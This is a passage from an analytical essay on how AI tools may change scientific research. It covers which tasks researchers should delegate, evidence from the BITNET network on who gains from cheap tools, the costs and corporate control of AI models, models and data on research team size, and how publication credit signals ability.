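People can also study finished results instead of searching for them, as Juhász suggests, but Thurston's early career shows how this can go wrong. He quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to avoid the subject, and graduate students stopped studying it. Thurston thought it still had good questions. He blamed his own papers, which were hard for newcomers to read, and the lack of chances for others to reach their own understanding and earn credit for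 theorems.

This is only one person's recollection, but it supports the Fields medallists' fear that rapid solutions could damage a field. An AI system that publishes hundreds of results could have the same effect on many fields at once. Clear explanations would remove one of the two causes that Thurston identified. To remove the other, mathematicians would need to find enough satisfaction and reward in work that doesn't depend on being first to prove a theorem.

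Researchers have also given up many skills that few of them now miss, such as doing by hand the calculations that statistical software now does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when people gave up such tasks in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as the specialists who made the tools. They add that people still judged the results, whereas AI can do the whole job, including the checking. Early scientific computing fits this reply, because computers did the arithmetic and scientists still made the judgements.

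### When to hand over a task

Heidari and Mohseni give the most detailed account of how much of this work people should keep. They assume that AI is better than people at the core tasks of research, so that future advances in AI will not make their argument obsolete. They hold that one essential aim of science is human understanding that a community shares and passes on. They therefore argue that researchers should hand a task over to AI only if their community can still explain, defend and challenge the results, and will keep the skills to do so. They also argue that people should decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

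Under this test, software could find and screen papers for a systematic review, because most of the understanding comes from putting the findings together. It could not replace an ethnographer, whose relationship with the people she studies is her method. Beginners would practise the main skills of research without AI until they were competent.

The test does not require people to understand a result before they use it. Heidari and Mohseni distinguish "verified" findings from "understood" ones. An AI-discovered drug that worked in clinical trials would count as verified, and doctors could prescribe it while researchers studied why it worked. Doctors used general anaesthesia this way for more than a century. Researchers would give priority to explaining results whose failure would do the most harm.

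They concede that money spent on understanding results that already work cannot pay for new ones. A patient waiting for a cure may reasonably object to that spending. They support it partly because people need to catch AI's mistakes, a reason that would matter less if AI proved reliable and independent checks confirmed it. They also argue that understanding is valuable in itself and that a society should be able to govern itself, and experiments cannot settle how much those are worth.

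Heidari and Mohseni also disclose that the wording of their test began as suggestions from Claude, which drafted parts of the paper. Heidari wrote the original argument and first draft without AI. By their standard this is acceptable if they can defend the result, so the test lets people who are already experts delegate a good deal.

### Telling useful difficulty from drudgery

The psychologist Robert Bjork calls obstacles that improve learning "desirable difficulties". Researchers can check whether an obstacle is one by giving randomly chosen learners a tool that removes it, then later testing everyone without the tool. Bastani and colleagues came close to doing this. Students learned less when a chatbot removed the need to work out an answer. When it instead gave hints to students who were stuck, their exam results did not noticeably suffer, so being stuck without help was probably not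 teaching them much.

Fan proposes a larger programme of such experiments, in which AI would supply answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. Researchers would record how people used the AI and link those records to later tests of what they could do without it. Nobody has yet run such experiments on scientific research. The gains that followed the automation of calculation suggest that most hand calculation was drudgery, but the study of university computers measured papers and citations, not what scientists understood.

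Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, describes a case in which the two kinds of difficulty were separate. He submitted a sixty-page proof intended to show that no three-by-three magic square contains nine different square numbers. In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. A reviewer suspected a hidden mistake and advised him to write the proof in Lean. Fukui had never used Lean, so AI agents did most of the typing over the following months.

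The work forced him to state a claim that his manuscript had relied on without proving. He had shown that certain formulas were not squares of polynomials, but he needed to show that their values were never square numbers. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but it equals 1, a square number, when t is 0.

Fukui could leave most of the typing to machines and still learn where his proof failed. Stating exactly what he had to prove was the useful part. This is a single, self-reported case, and a professional might have seen the gap without Lean.

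The same task can also be useful for one person and drudgery for another. Heidari and Mohseni would let experienced researchers leave routine bugs to AI, but they want beginners to find and fix their own mistakes so that they learn to avoid them. Experiments on research skills would therefore have to test beginners and experts separately.

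## Who gains when research tools become cheap

Beginners and experts also stand to gain different amounts when a tool gets cheaper, as do researchers at rich and poor universities. The people who already do the most research might gain most, because they have the most work for the tool to speed up. Or everyone else might gain most, because the tool gives them something that only well-equipped departments used to have. Economists have studied this question most closely in the case of BITNET, a 1980s computer network.

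### BITNET and the middle-ranked universities

BITNET linked the mainframe computers of American universities, starting with the City University of New York and Yale in May 1981. Researchers used it to send e-mail and data files. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, examined its effect on papers in seven leading electrical engineering journals from 1977 to 1991. They thought it could widen the gap between top universities and the rest, because top universities published the most and so might have had the most to collaborate on. But top universities also had lasers and other expensive equipment, and BITNET let them send their data to skilled people elsewhere for analysis, which could narrow the gap.

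The 289 universities in the study form 41,616 possible pairs. Agrawal and Goldfarb recorded whether each pair published together in each year, then used difference-in-differences to compare pairs that were both on BITNET with pairs in which at least one university was not. Once both had joined, their rate of collaboration rose by 85%. But only about one pair in 1,000 published together in a typical year, and BITNET added slightly less than one more pair per 1,000.

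Collaboration between two universities rose only after both had joined BITNET, not when just one had. This makes it less likely that ambitious universities happened to join when they were about to collaborate more anyway.

Middle-ranked universities gained the most. Their collaboration with top-ranked universities rose by more than 150%, while no other combination of ranks showed a clear increase. They also published about half a paper more per year in the seven journals, a large gain given their average of 0.86 papers a year over the whole period. Top-ranked and low-ranked universities had no clear change in output.

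Most of this benefit was local. When a top-ranked and a middle-ranked university were within 100 kilometres of each other, like Harvard and Northeastern, BITNET had about ten times as much effect on them as on similar pairs farther apart. Researchers mostly collaborate with people they know, and they are more likely to know people who work nearby.

The seven journals published a fairly constant number of papers, so when some institutions published more in them, others mostly published less. Over the 1980s, the top universities' share fell from 84.0% to 81.8%, while the middle-ranked universities' share rose from 5.8% to 7.8%. The study shows that BITNET changed who took part in this research, but it cannot show whether engineers made more discoveries.

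### Women, younger scientists and smaller universities

Ding, Levin and colleagues followed 3,114 life scientists at 314 American institutions over 25 years for *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns* (2010). According to the University of Missouri–St. Louis, where two of the researchers worked, BITNET, an early network that carried e-mail, raised publications by 18% at the lowest-ranked institutions relative to the highest-ranked, and by 12% for women relative to men. Anne Winkler, an economist on the study, suggested that women had more household responsibilities and so could travel to fewer conferences. If so, e-mail would have given them contacts that men were already making in person.

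An earlier draft with a slightly larger sample, *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns* (2009), also examined the standing of the journals scientists published in. BITNET raised output by 17% at universities ranked 26th to 50th and by 6% at lower-ranked ones, but not at the top 25. Average journal standing improved only at the top 25, where it rose by 11%. BITNET may therefore have narrowed the gap between universities in number of papers but widened it in prestige. Scientists who had finished their doctorates 9 to 14 years earlier published about 16% more, while the most senior did not benefit.

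These figures apply only to universities that had joined BITNET. Nearly all of the top 25 joined within about five years, but only half of the institutions outside the top 50 had joined by the end of 1990. If BITNET raised output by 6% at the lower-ranked institutions that had it, the average gain across all lower-ranked institutions was only 3%.

BITNET also increased university patenting. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, compared areas around universities that had already joined the network with areas around universities that joined later. BITNET added 0.3 university patents per 100,000 local people, mostly from inventors who had never worked together before. The whole effect came from universities outside cities. Because the measure is per person, an extra patent counts for more where fewer people live, which may explain some of this difference.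 The average patent also received fewer citations than before, so the extra patents were probably less important than the existing ones.

### What an elite university was worth

If e-mail gives outsiders some of what elite universities offer, working at one should matter less. Kim, Morse and Zingales tested this in *Are elite universities losing their competitive edge?* (2009), with data on economics and finance academics who had worked at any of 25 leading North American universities between 1970 and 2001. They followed people who changed jobs to separate a university's effect from a person's own ability. In the 1970s, an economist who moved to a top-five university could expect to publish 1.68 more quality-adjusted pages a year, a 60% gain on the average of 2.79. By the 1990s, that gain had almost disappeared.

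In the 1970s, people also published more if they had productive colleagues in their own department, but this was no longer true by the 1990s. Kim and colleagues attribute the change to cheaper communication. Among the papers that scholars at the top 25 universities published in leading journals, the share with a coauthor at a non-elite university rose from about 32% to 61%. But the advantage of being at an elite university was already shrinking in the 1980s, before most economists were online, so faxes, cheaper phone calls and cheaper flights probably contributed.

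Elite universities still pulled further ahead in average output. The gap between them and other universities has two parts:

gap in output per person = effect of the place + difference between the people

Universities' effect on their researchers' productivity fell to roughly zero, but the difference between the researchers themselves grew by more, because the most productive ones gathered at prestigious universities. Salaries rose most at the universities whose effect on productivity had fallen most, perhaps because researchers who no longer needed a particular university could bargain harder with it. Cheaper communication meant that researchers no longer depended on being at an elite university, but it did not make universities more equal.

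### When a tool opens or closes a task

BITNET carried everyone's messages equally well, whereas AI tools do part of the research, so their value depends more on what the user can add. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish between tools that "open" a task and tools that "close" it. A tool opens a task if it reduces the need for narrow technical skill, so that more people can do the task. One predicted example is AI that helps social scientists work out cause and effect, which could let people with general analytical training do studies that used to need a specialist. A tool closes a task if it is useful mainly to people with a scarce skill, which makes it harder for others to take part. The predicted example is in theoretical physics, where AI might help only those who can formulate a good hypothesis.

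A simple calculation shows when each should happen. Suppose three researchers produce results worth 3, 5 and 8, and colleagues ignore any result worth less than half as much as the best one.

| | Weakest | Middle | Strongest | Standard to meet | Researchers who meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 3 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Tool adds 4 to each result | 7 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Tool multiplies results by 1, 2 and 4 | 3 | 10 | 32 | 16 | 1 |

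A tool that gives everyone the same help lets more researchers contribute to a task, but one that multiplies the strongest researcher's work the most can shut out the middle researcher, even though the middle researcher's results are now worth twice as much as before. This also requires the standard to rise with the best work. If it stayed at 4, the middle researcher would still meet it. A fixed standard is realistic when people only need something that works, such as a program that controls a telescope, and a rising one when researchers compete for jobs or journal space.

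Free web search seems to have helped skilled researchers most, since the strongest mainland Chinese economists lost the most when Google withdrew. AI may also help skilled researchers most. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. This suggests that experts can improve on the AI's work in ways a beginner could not, but it could also mean that the AI gave worse answers to harder questions. Two of the three researchers worked at OpenAI, and the third was its paid contractor.

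The scarce skill may be using AI. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, model a workforce in which only some people have this skill. As AI improves, those who have it take over tasks from the others, and their relative pay rises. If more people learn to use AI, the pay gap shrinks and total output rises by more, which is an argument for training. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI already publish more than those who don't, though AI may not be the reason.

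A tool can also raise both total output and inequality. In another model by Agrawal and colleagues, output depends heavily on whether any task has too few people, while pay becomes more unequal when people crowd into a few tasks. They measure staffing with the geometric mean, which is low if any task has almost no one working on it, and crowding with entropy, which is low if most people do the same task. A simplified example has 100 researchers and four tasks.

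| | Questions | Ideas | Designs | Tests | Geometric mean | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 40 | 19 | 1 | 13.2 | 1.09 |
| After AI | 10 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 16.3 | 0.94 |

The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four numbers. It rises by about 23%, mostly because ten people now work on testing instead of one. Entropy falls because 70 researchers now work on ideas. In the model, the field therefore produces more while pay becomes less equal. Agrawal and colleagues think this could happen in the social sciences if AI makes data analysis easy and the few people with the best ideas earn a premium.

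### The price of AI for researchers

Many researchers can already afford basic AI tools. *Cost and Budget*, a guide for economists, suggests that $20 a month is enough for a chatbot that can help with writing, literature searches and simple programming. Tools that can write and run a whole analysis cost $100 to $200 a month. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a 2026 study by researchers at Google and other institutions, scientists reported that AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week, although people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. If a $20-a-month chatbot saved that much time, each hour saved would cost about 66 cents.

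Universities seldom pay for these tools. *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか*, a Japanese series about AI and biologists, reports on a March 2026 survey of 10,480 researchers in 117 countries and regions. Among the researchers, 45.4% used their main AI tool for free, 41.3% paid for it themselves and 11.1% used one their institution paid for. By contrast, universities paid for BITNET, and from 1986 each institution's membership fee depended on its budget.

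When researchers pay for themselves, a flat price takes a larger share of income from those in poorer countries. A $20 monthly subscription would take a tenth of a doctoral student's income at $200 a month, but less than 1% at $3,000. The international survey's averages obscure any such differences, and good data on access to AI among researchers in poorer countries are scarce. In the survey, 47.8% of researchers with less than three years' experience often used AI to gather information, compared with 33.4% of those with 20 years or more. Junior scientists may therefore benefit most from cheap AI, much as younger scientists gained more from BITNET than the most senior did.

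The cost rises steeply when AI agents carry out long projects. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026) explains that an agent rereads everything it has done so far before each new action. If every step adds n tokens, an agent that takes k steps will read

n × (1 + 2 + ... + k) = n × k(k + 1)/2

tokens in total. Ten steps require 55n tokens and 100 steps require 5,050n, so a project ten times as long costs about 92 times as much to read. Companies can reduce this cost by charging less for text that the model has already processed. But agents also can't predict how many tokens they will need, which is a bigger problem for a small laboratory than for a company that can absorb an unexpected bill.

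Some researchers at OpenAI use more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day, according to ITPro. Ten days at that rate would pay a postdoctoral researcher $70,000, a plausible annual salary in the United States. The average price of a million tokens did fall from over $2 in June 2026 to 99 cents in early September. But lower prices need not mean lower bills. Fortune (2026) reports an analysis by the consulting firm Bain, which found that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450%. Total spending would then have risen to

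0.5 × 5.5 = 2.75 times

its earlier level. Part of the reason is that companies moved to newer models and gave agents longer tasks. A researcher who wants help with one analysis benefits from every fall in price. But a researcher who competes with a richer laboratory may fall further behind if that laboratory spends its savings on more agents.

### Who controls the best models

The largest technology companies can spend far more on AI than any university. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026) puts the AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion in 2025 and a projected $650 billion in 2026. The US National Science Foundation, which funds research in most of the sciences, has a budget of about $9 billion a year. Much of the companies' computing power serves paying customers, so the comparison exaggerates their advantage in research. But they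 can move some of it to a scientific problem, as OpenAI did with the Navier–Stokes equations. They can also outbid universities for researchers. Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher $250 million over four years.

Some of the best models are not for sale. Even a university with unlimited money could not have run OpenAI's searches for proofs, because they relied on internal models. How much this matters depends on the kind of research. If a company keeps a model to itself for six months, a laboratory that needs five years to develop a drug loses little. But in those six months the company could settle most of the famous conjectures that had become solvable with the model.

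Research on laboratory mice suggests that control over a tool affects who uses it, even when the tool stays the same. The 2009 draft by Ding and colleagues describes work by Fiona Murray and others on genetically engineered mice whose use the chemical company DuPont restricted, until two agreements with the US National Institutes of Health removed many of the restrictions. Citations to the original mouse papers then grew faster from institutions new to the mice than from those that had already worked with them. Another study found that when biological materials moved to shared research centres, researchers outside the top 50 American universities increased their use of the related papers more than researchers at those universities did.

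A private owner can also share, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold's predictions. In *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Google DeepMind acknowledges that scientists will need new ways to access AI agents. But a company can later withdraw what it shares or start charging for it.

Public institutions can build alternatives. Schneier on Security's *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* describes Apertus, a free language model from two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Apertus is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers that determine its behavior and run it on their own computers. Its training data and development process are also public. No company can take it away from researchers who have a copy, but they still need computers to run it, and its makers did not design it to compete with the most powerful models.

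### Which tools favour outsiders

BITNET was cheap for its users, took little skill to use and belonged to no single company, and it mostly benefited people outside the elite. Cheap chatbots also take little skill to use, so on tasks where competent work is enough, they will probably help beginners and researchers at smaller universities most. But a low price does not guarantee equal gains, since free web search seems to have favoured the strongest researchers. When users compete with one another and need good judgement to benefit from a tool, the gains will probably go mainly to those who were already ahead.

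Large searches by AI agents are expensive, and a few companies control the best models, so those companies and their partners are likely to gain most in fields where being first matters. Falling prices will help others only if the companies release the models soon enough. So a government that wants more equal access would probably do more by giving universities time on powerful agents than by buying researchers chatbot subscriptions, except in countries where $20 a month is a large share of a researcher's income.

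## How research teams change

Research teams grew throughout the second half of the 20th century, and AI could prolong that growth or reverse it. A laboratory that can afford powerful AI agents can take on more experiments and analyses because each one is cheaper, so it may need more people. But the agents also do some of the work that its employees used to do, which could reduce the number it needs.

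### A model of the laboratory

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, puts both effects into one model. Its laboratory has a leader, who supplies judgement, and other members, who run experiments, write code, collect data or work out proofs. Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, calls the members' work execution. The laboratory's output is

output = C^(1−β) × X^β

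where C is the leader's ability, X is the amount of execution, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to execution. If β is 0.6, doubling the execution raises output by only about 52%, because the leader has a limited amount of attention to divide among projects.

Suppose AI does a share σ of the tasks that make up execution, and each of these tasks costs a fraction r of what it would cost to have a member do it. Relative to its cost before AI, a unit of execution now costs

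c = 1 − (1 − r)σ

The laboratory expands until another unit of execution would cost more than it is worth. It therefore multiplies its execution by 1/c^(1/(1−β)), but the members do only the remaining share, 1 − σ. Compared with the number before AI, the number of members is

(1 − σ) / c^(1/(1−β))

Automation shrinks the top of this fraction, which reduces the number of members. It also shrinks the bottom, which increases it. If β is 0.6, AI costs 10% as much as a person and every task is codifiable, then c is 0.55 when AI does half the tasks, and the number of members is multiplied by

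(1 − 0.5) / 0.55^2.5 ≈ 2.2

The table gives the same calculation for higher levels of automation. The last column shows the results if the laboratory could not increase its spending on execution, a constraint that is not part of Fourie's model.

| Share of tasks automated | Cost of a unit of execution | Amount of execution | Members | Members with a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
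| 50% | 0.55 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.91 |
| 93% | 0.163 | 93 | 6.5 | 0.43 |
| 99% | 0.109 | 255 | 2.5 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 316 | 0 | 0 |

In Fourie's model, the team keeps growing long after AI has taken over most of the work. At 93% automation, members do only 7% of the execution, but the total amount of execution is 93 times larger. Between 93% and 99% automation, the members' share falls from 7% to 1% while total execution less than triples, so the team shrinks. At full automation only the leader is left, much as Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis.

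The number of members peaks when the share of automated tasks reaches

s* = (β − r) / (β(1 − r))

which is 0.5/0.54, or about 92.6%, in this example. Cheaper AI postpones the peak, because it gives the laboratory more reason to expand. If AI cost 5% as much as a person instead of 10%, the team would not start shrinking until AI did 96.5% of the tasks. If AI cost 60% as much or more, the team would never grow at all.

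Few teams would shrink much in this model, because most research includes some tasks that need a person. If 5% of tasks always needed one, automation would stop at 95% and the team would end up at 6.2 times its original size, only slightly below its peak. If more than 7.4% of tasks always needed a person, the team would never shrink.

The expansion is the most doubtful part. At its peak, the laboratory spends 15 times as much on execution as it did at the start. A company that profits from its discoveries might do that, but a university laboratory with a fixed grant could not, and its team would shrink from the beginning. Fourie also holds wages constant. One laboratory could perhaps hire six times as many people at the going rate, but a whole field would have to raise pay or train far more researchers.

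### When teams might peak

To put dates on the peak, Fourie needed an estimate of how much research AI can do. He used METR's measure of the longest software tasks, in hours of human work, that AI completes half the time. If AI can manage tasks of a hours and the typical codifiable research task takes h hours, he assumes that AI can do a share

a / (a + h)

of such tasks. If the typical task takes 8 hours, AI that manages 8-hour tasks can do half of them. To reach the 92.6% threshold, it would have to manage 100-hour tasks.

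Nobody knows the true values of β, r or h, so Fourie ran the calculation 20,000 times with different plausible values. The median threshold was 91%, and the middle 90% of results ranged from 75% to 97%. If researchers used AI for everything as soon as it was capable, a fully codifiable team would most likely peak in early 2027. If adoption and publication took another six months to two years, the peak would most likely come in mid-2028.

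The forecast depends heavily on adoption. When Fourie assumed that researchers would eventually use AI for 80% to 100% of codifiable tasks, team size peaked in only half of the runs. His range for the threshold implies that if use levelled off below 75%, the chance of a peak would be less than 5%. Mathematicians who decline to use AI could therefore keep teams growing in this model.

Fourie also ranked 30 fields by how much physical work their papers involved, using 120 abstracts from each. Algebra and number theory scored zero, as did theoretical computer science, while organic chemistry scored above 0.9. Seven fields, including political science, fell below the 7.4% limit, and economics narrowly missed it. But work that isn't physical may still need a person. A politician, for example, may not agree to be interviewed by a machine. Fourie gives dates only for the two fields that scored zero,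 where he expects 2027 or 2028 to be the last year of growth.

The data so far show no effect of AI on team size. The model implies that, as long as automation is limited, teams should grow fastest in research that involves little physical work. Fourie tested this by following 2,279 research leaders and their 36,186 preprints (papers released before journal review) up to December 2025. The estimate had the opposite sign to the model's prediction, but its standard error was larger than the estimate, so it is compatible with no effect and with sizeable effects in either direction. Extending the data to June 2026 also showed no effect.

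Fourie argues that the test came too early. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026, 20% regularly used AI agents that write code, and most of the growth in their use had come since late December 2025. This defence is reasonable, but it also means the result cannot support the model, since teams would look unchanged if AI had no effect on their size. Fourie proposes a better test for 2030, when data through 2029 will be available. If AI has passed the threshold by then and the two fields show no peak in authors per paper, at least one of his assumptions must be wrong. One assumption is that authors per paper reflects the size of a laboratory, but a laboratory could also grow by running more projects with the same number of people on each.

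### Who did what after ChatGPT

PLOS ONE, a journal that covers most of the sciences, publishes a standard statement of what each author contributed to a paper, which an author list alone doesn't show. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) used these statements from 117,211 papers published between 2018 and 2025 and grouped the contributions into six tasks: ideation, data and coding, execution, writing, coordination, and funding and resources.

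They expected language models to reduce the number of people on each task. A biologist who once needed a programmer's help can now get some of that help from a chatbot, so a second person adds less than before. They also expected each person to do fewer kinds of task. Someone who designed an analysis often stays involved in the writing only to explain a few choices, which a chatbot can often explain from the code. Researchers might therefore become able to do more kinds of task while specialising in fewer.

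The results partly fit these expectations. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of authors credited with writing fell by 2.7 percentage points, after adjusting for differences in team size, experience and field. The share fell by 2.6 points for ideation, 1.4 for coordination and 0.9 for execution. The share for data and coding had been rising before 2022 and then stalled. These changes are small, since in teams of ten, a fall of 2.6 points means about one fewer person credited with ideation in every four papers.

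Roles also became slightly narrower and more distinct. The average author did 0.08 fewer of the six tasks in 2025 than in 2022. Bianchini and Coroama measured the overlap between two authors as the number of tasks both did divided by the number either did. If one did ideation and writing and the other did writing and execution, their overlap would be 1/3. The average overlap was 0.52 in 2018 and 2019, and it fell by 0.018 between 2022 and 2025.

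These changes mostly undid an earlier increase. The average author did 3.22 of the six tasks in 2018 and 2019, and 3.21 in 2024 and 2025. The case for a break in the trend therefore depends on what would have happened after 2022 without language models. Bianchini and Coroama estimated this by extending the trend from 2018 to 2021, but the last two of those years fell in the pandemic. If the pandemic temporarily led colleagues to share more tasks, a return to normal would look like an effect of ChatGPT.

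The changes appeared mainly in new teams. Bianchini and Coroama called a team established only if exactly the same people had published together before, so nine old colleagues and one new student would count as a new team. Established teams did not depart significantly from their earlier trends in any of the six tasks. They have settled roles, and changing these takes time and can cause arguments about credit. Bianchini and Coroama compare this with electrification, when factories got the full benefit of electric power only after reorganising production around it. But only 213 teams appeared in the data both before and after ChatGPT, too few to show how the same people changed the way they worked.

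Zheng and colleagues, who also found scientists moving into new fields, got similar results on roles. They examined 137,120 papers and kept the 14 standard roles separate. The average author had 4.78 of these roles in 2022 and 4.56 in 2025. Most of the fall came from co-authors sharing fewer roles, not from papers involving fewer kinds of work. About 94% of the papers came from PLOS journals, so the two studies must have many papers in common, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than it looks.

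The share of papers that credited someone with software work rose from 40.6% in 2020–2022 to 43.4% in 2023–2025, and the share that credited someone with validation, or checking results, rose from 54.1% to 55.2%. Both roles were also more common in papers whose writing resembled a language model's. AI may create work for people as well as remove it, since someone has to build the software and check what it produces.

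In 2025, the average author's collaborators came from 5.2 fields, more than the 4.4 that Zheng and colleagues projected from the earlier trend. But among authors whose writing most resembled AI's, the range of their own research was less closely linked to the variety of their collaborators. Perhaps chatbots gave them some of the knowledge that others got from colleagues. However, this link was already weaker for them before ChatGPT, so AI can explain at most part of the difference.

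### Larger teams or smaller ones?

Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, found that projects using AI had larger planned teams, devoted more of their budgets to people and covered a wider range of tasks. They studied proposals to a large international funding agency, including rejected ones, and the publications that resulted. The projects that used AI had only modestly better scientific results, and the improvement was concentrated among the most successful projects.

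This looks like the growing phase of Fourie's model, but a simpler explanation is that team size depends on how a team uses AI. A hospital team training a model on medical scans may need to add a computer scientist, while a team using a chatbot to write code may need one fewer. More ambitious projects may also be more likely both to use AI and to need many people. Comparing proposals cannot separate these possibilities.

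Larger teams are compatible with fewer people on each task, because

team size × tasks per person = number of tasks × people per task

Suppose six people work on a project with six tasks and each person does three of them, so each task has three people. If the team grows to eight people, the project grows to eight tasks, and each person does only two, each task has two people. The team is larger, but its members have narrower roles and fewer of them work together on each task.

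The findings conflict more directly on team size. In Bianchini and Coroama's data, the average team shrank from 6.6 authors in 2018–2019 to 6.2 in 2024–2025. *Smaller, Younger, and More Impactful* (2026), based on 147,074 papers from PLoS journals and the Nature portfolio, links AI-assisted writing to smaller teams. Fourie finds no effect in either direction. Part of the conflict may come from what counts as AI use. Someone who polishes a paper with a chatbot and someone who builds a project around machine learning both use AI, but they have different reasons to hire. The evidence on team size is too mixed to support a general conclusion.

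Smaller teams also don't necessarily mean less human work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that AI redistributes research tasks and adds checking without reducing total labour. It warns that funders who see AI as labour-saving may cut research budgets. The rise in validation roles fits this argument, but contribution statements record whether someone did a task, not how long it took. Total labour also depends on how many more projects people start.

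### Why the timing does not prove a cause

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and was available to almost every researcher at once. Researchers therefore have a clear date for a before-and-after comparison but no unaffected group, so they can't use difference-in-differences to separate ChatGPT's effect from other changes. Zheng and colleagues mention changes in funding and new habits of remote collaboration after the pandemic as examples. Conventions about who gets credit may have changed too. Bianchini and Coroama accept that they have not established a cause, but they know of no other development that would explain the size, timing and pattern of the changes they observed.

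However, language models don't explain this pattern very well. Bianchini and Coroama expected larger effects on coding and writing than on ideation. They cite data from June and July 2026 in which writing and communication made up more than 30% of scientists' research requests to ChatGPT, and ideation only 7%. Yet participation in ideation fell almost as much as participation in writing, and participation in data and coding was back at its 2022 level by 2025. The timing doesn't fit well either. Much of the research published in 2023 must have begun before ChatGPT existed, so an effect should have been weak at first and grown later.

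Comparing heavy and light users of AI would help, but it is hard to tell them apart. Bianchini and Coroama tried two methods of detecting AI-written text but abandoned them because the methods flagged papers written before language models were available. Zheng and colleagues identified heavy users by writing style, but those users already differed from light users before 2023.

An earlier tool, the Kinect, provides a cleaner test. Microsoft released this cheap motion sensor for video games in 2010, and researchers soon used it in place of much more expensive equipment. It mattered a great deal for research on motion sensing but hardly at all for most other subjects, which gave the management scholar Florenta Teodoridis a natural comparison group for studying its effect on collaboration. Bianchini and Coroama cite her work as evidence that cheaper research technology can replace specialists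 in a team.

The Kinect case makes it more plausible that language models have a similar effect. But the Kinect replaced a particular kind of expertise, whereas a chatbot offers some help with almost every task, including those of the person who might otherwise have hired the specialist. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether whole teams will shrink.

### Supervised pipelines or mixed communities

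Jeannot (2026), a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, expects research to change as manufacturing did. In *The Industrialization of Research*, he describes a craft model in which a researcher chooses a question, designs and runs the experiments, and interprets the results, using judgement at every step. In his pipeline model, AI agents do most of these steps while people supervise. He compares the researcher's new position to that of a craftsman who becomes a machine operator.

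Jeannot's main example is the Genesis Mission, a programme that the US Department of Energy announced in late 2025. It aims to double scientific productivity within ten years by connecting AI agents to supercomputers and 17 national laboratories. Jeannot sees large benefits but worries about the effect on hiring. If AI can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, an institution may reasonably hire fewer students and buy more computing. The computers will be obsolete in three to five years, whereas a student may go on to do research and train others for thirty years. A laboratory that pays for both out of this year's budget has little reason to count those later benefits. With fewer students, fewer people would learn to do the work that supervisors have to judge.

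In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Ross King is more optimistic. He helped build Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in physical experiments. He imagines thousands of AI scientists working together on one problem and sending experiments to automated laboratories around the world. People would work in the same system, and each task would go to whichever person, machine or mixed team had proved best at it. A mathematician might let AI search for a proof but still choose the conjecture and explain why it matters. A chemist might let AI run routine experiments but decide whether to run the dangerous ones.

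King accepts that mixed teams may not always work well. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and often hurt when the AI was better. King also points to chess, where a human partner who improved an early program's play may only hold back a stronger one. His principle of giving tasks to whoever does them best could therefore leave people with fewer and fewer tasks, and bring his communities closer to Jeannot's pipeline.

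Both futures could happen, in different fields. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations already looked like a pipeline, with a few staff directing about 10,000 agents. Research that depends on patients or fieldwork has fewer steps that can be automated, so researchers there are more likely to remain working partners.

If Jeannot is right, laboratories should start spending a larger share of their money on computing and hiring fewer doctoral students, even as they produce more results. The proposals that Hosseinioun and colleagues studied instead put relatively more money into people. But those projects had already led to publications by March 2026, so they could not have been planned with today's agents in mind. Contribution statements give mixed evidence. Validation roles have become more common, which would fit a shift towards people working as supervisors, but fewer papers credit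 anyone with supervision. That role usually means supervising people, though, and the standard list has no separate role for supervising machines.

King's view would gain support if people and AI together did better on some research problems than either alone, especially if the advantage lasted as models improved. *TasteVal* had experts and models choose experiments separately, so it cannot show whether they would have done better together. A funding agency could test this and the effect of AI on hiring in one trial. It could give some new laboratories, chosen at random, access to powerful AI agents and give others the same value in cash, then record whom they hire, who does which tasks and what they discover. New laboratories would be the best place to start because established teams seem slow to reorganise.

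## Credit, hiring and checking when results are cheap

Universities and funding agencies decide whom to hire and support largely by what people have published. A good paper is useful in itself, but it is also evidence of its author's ability, because most people could not have written it. The first person to prove a theorem gets the credit, which helps them get jobs and grants. This system relies on the signal claim, so it works only while good papers are hard to produce.

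### Why hard results were good evidence

Suppose that a job is worth three years of work to every candidate, so nobody will spend longer than that trying to get it. A strong candidate needs one year to write a good paper and a weak candidate needs four. If the hiring committee asks for one paper, only the strong candidates will write it. More generally, asking for n papers separates the two groups if

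n × strong candidate's time per paper < 3 < n × weak candidate's time per paper

| | Strong candidate's time per paper | Weak candidate's time per paper | Requirements that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 year | 4 years | 1 or 2 papers |
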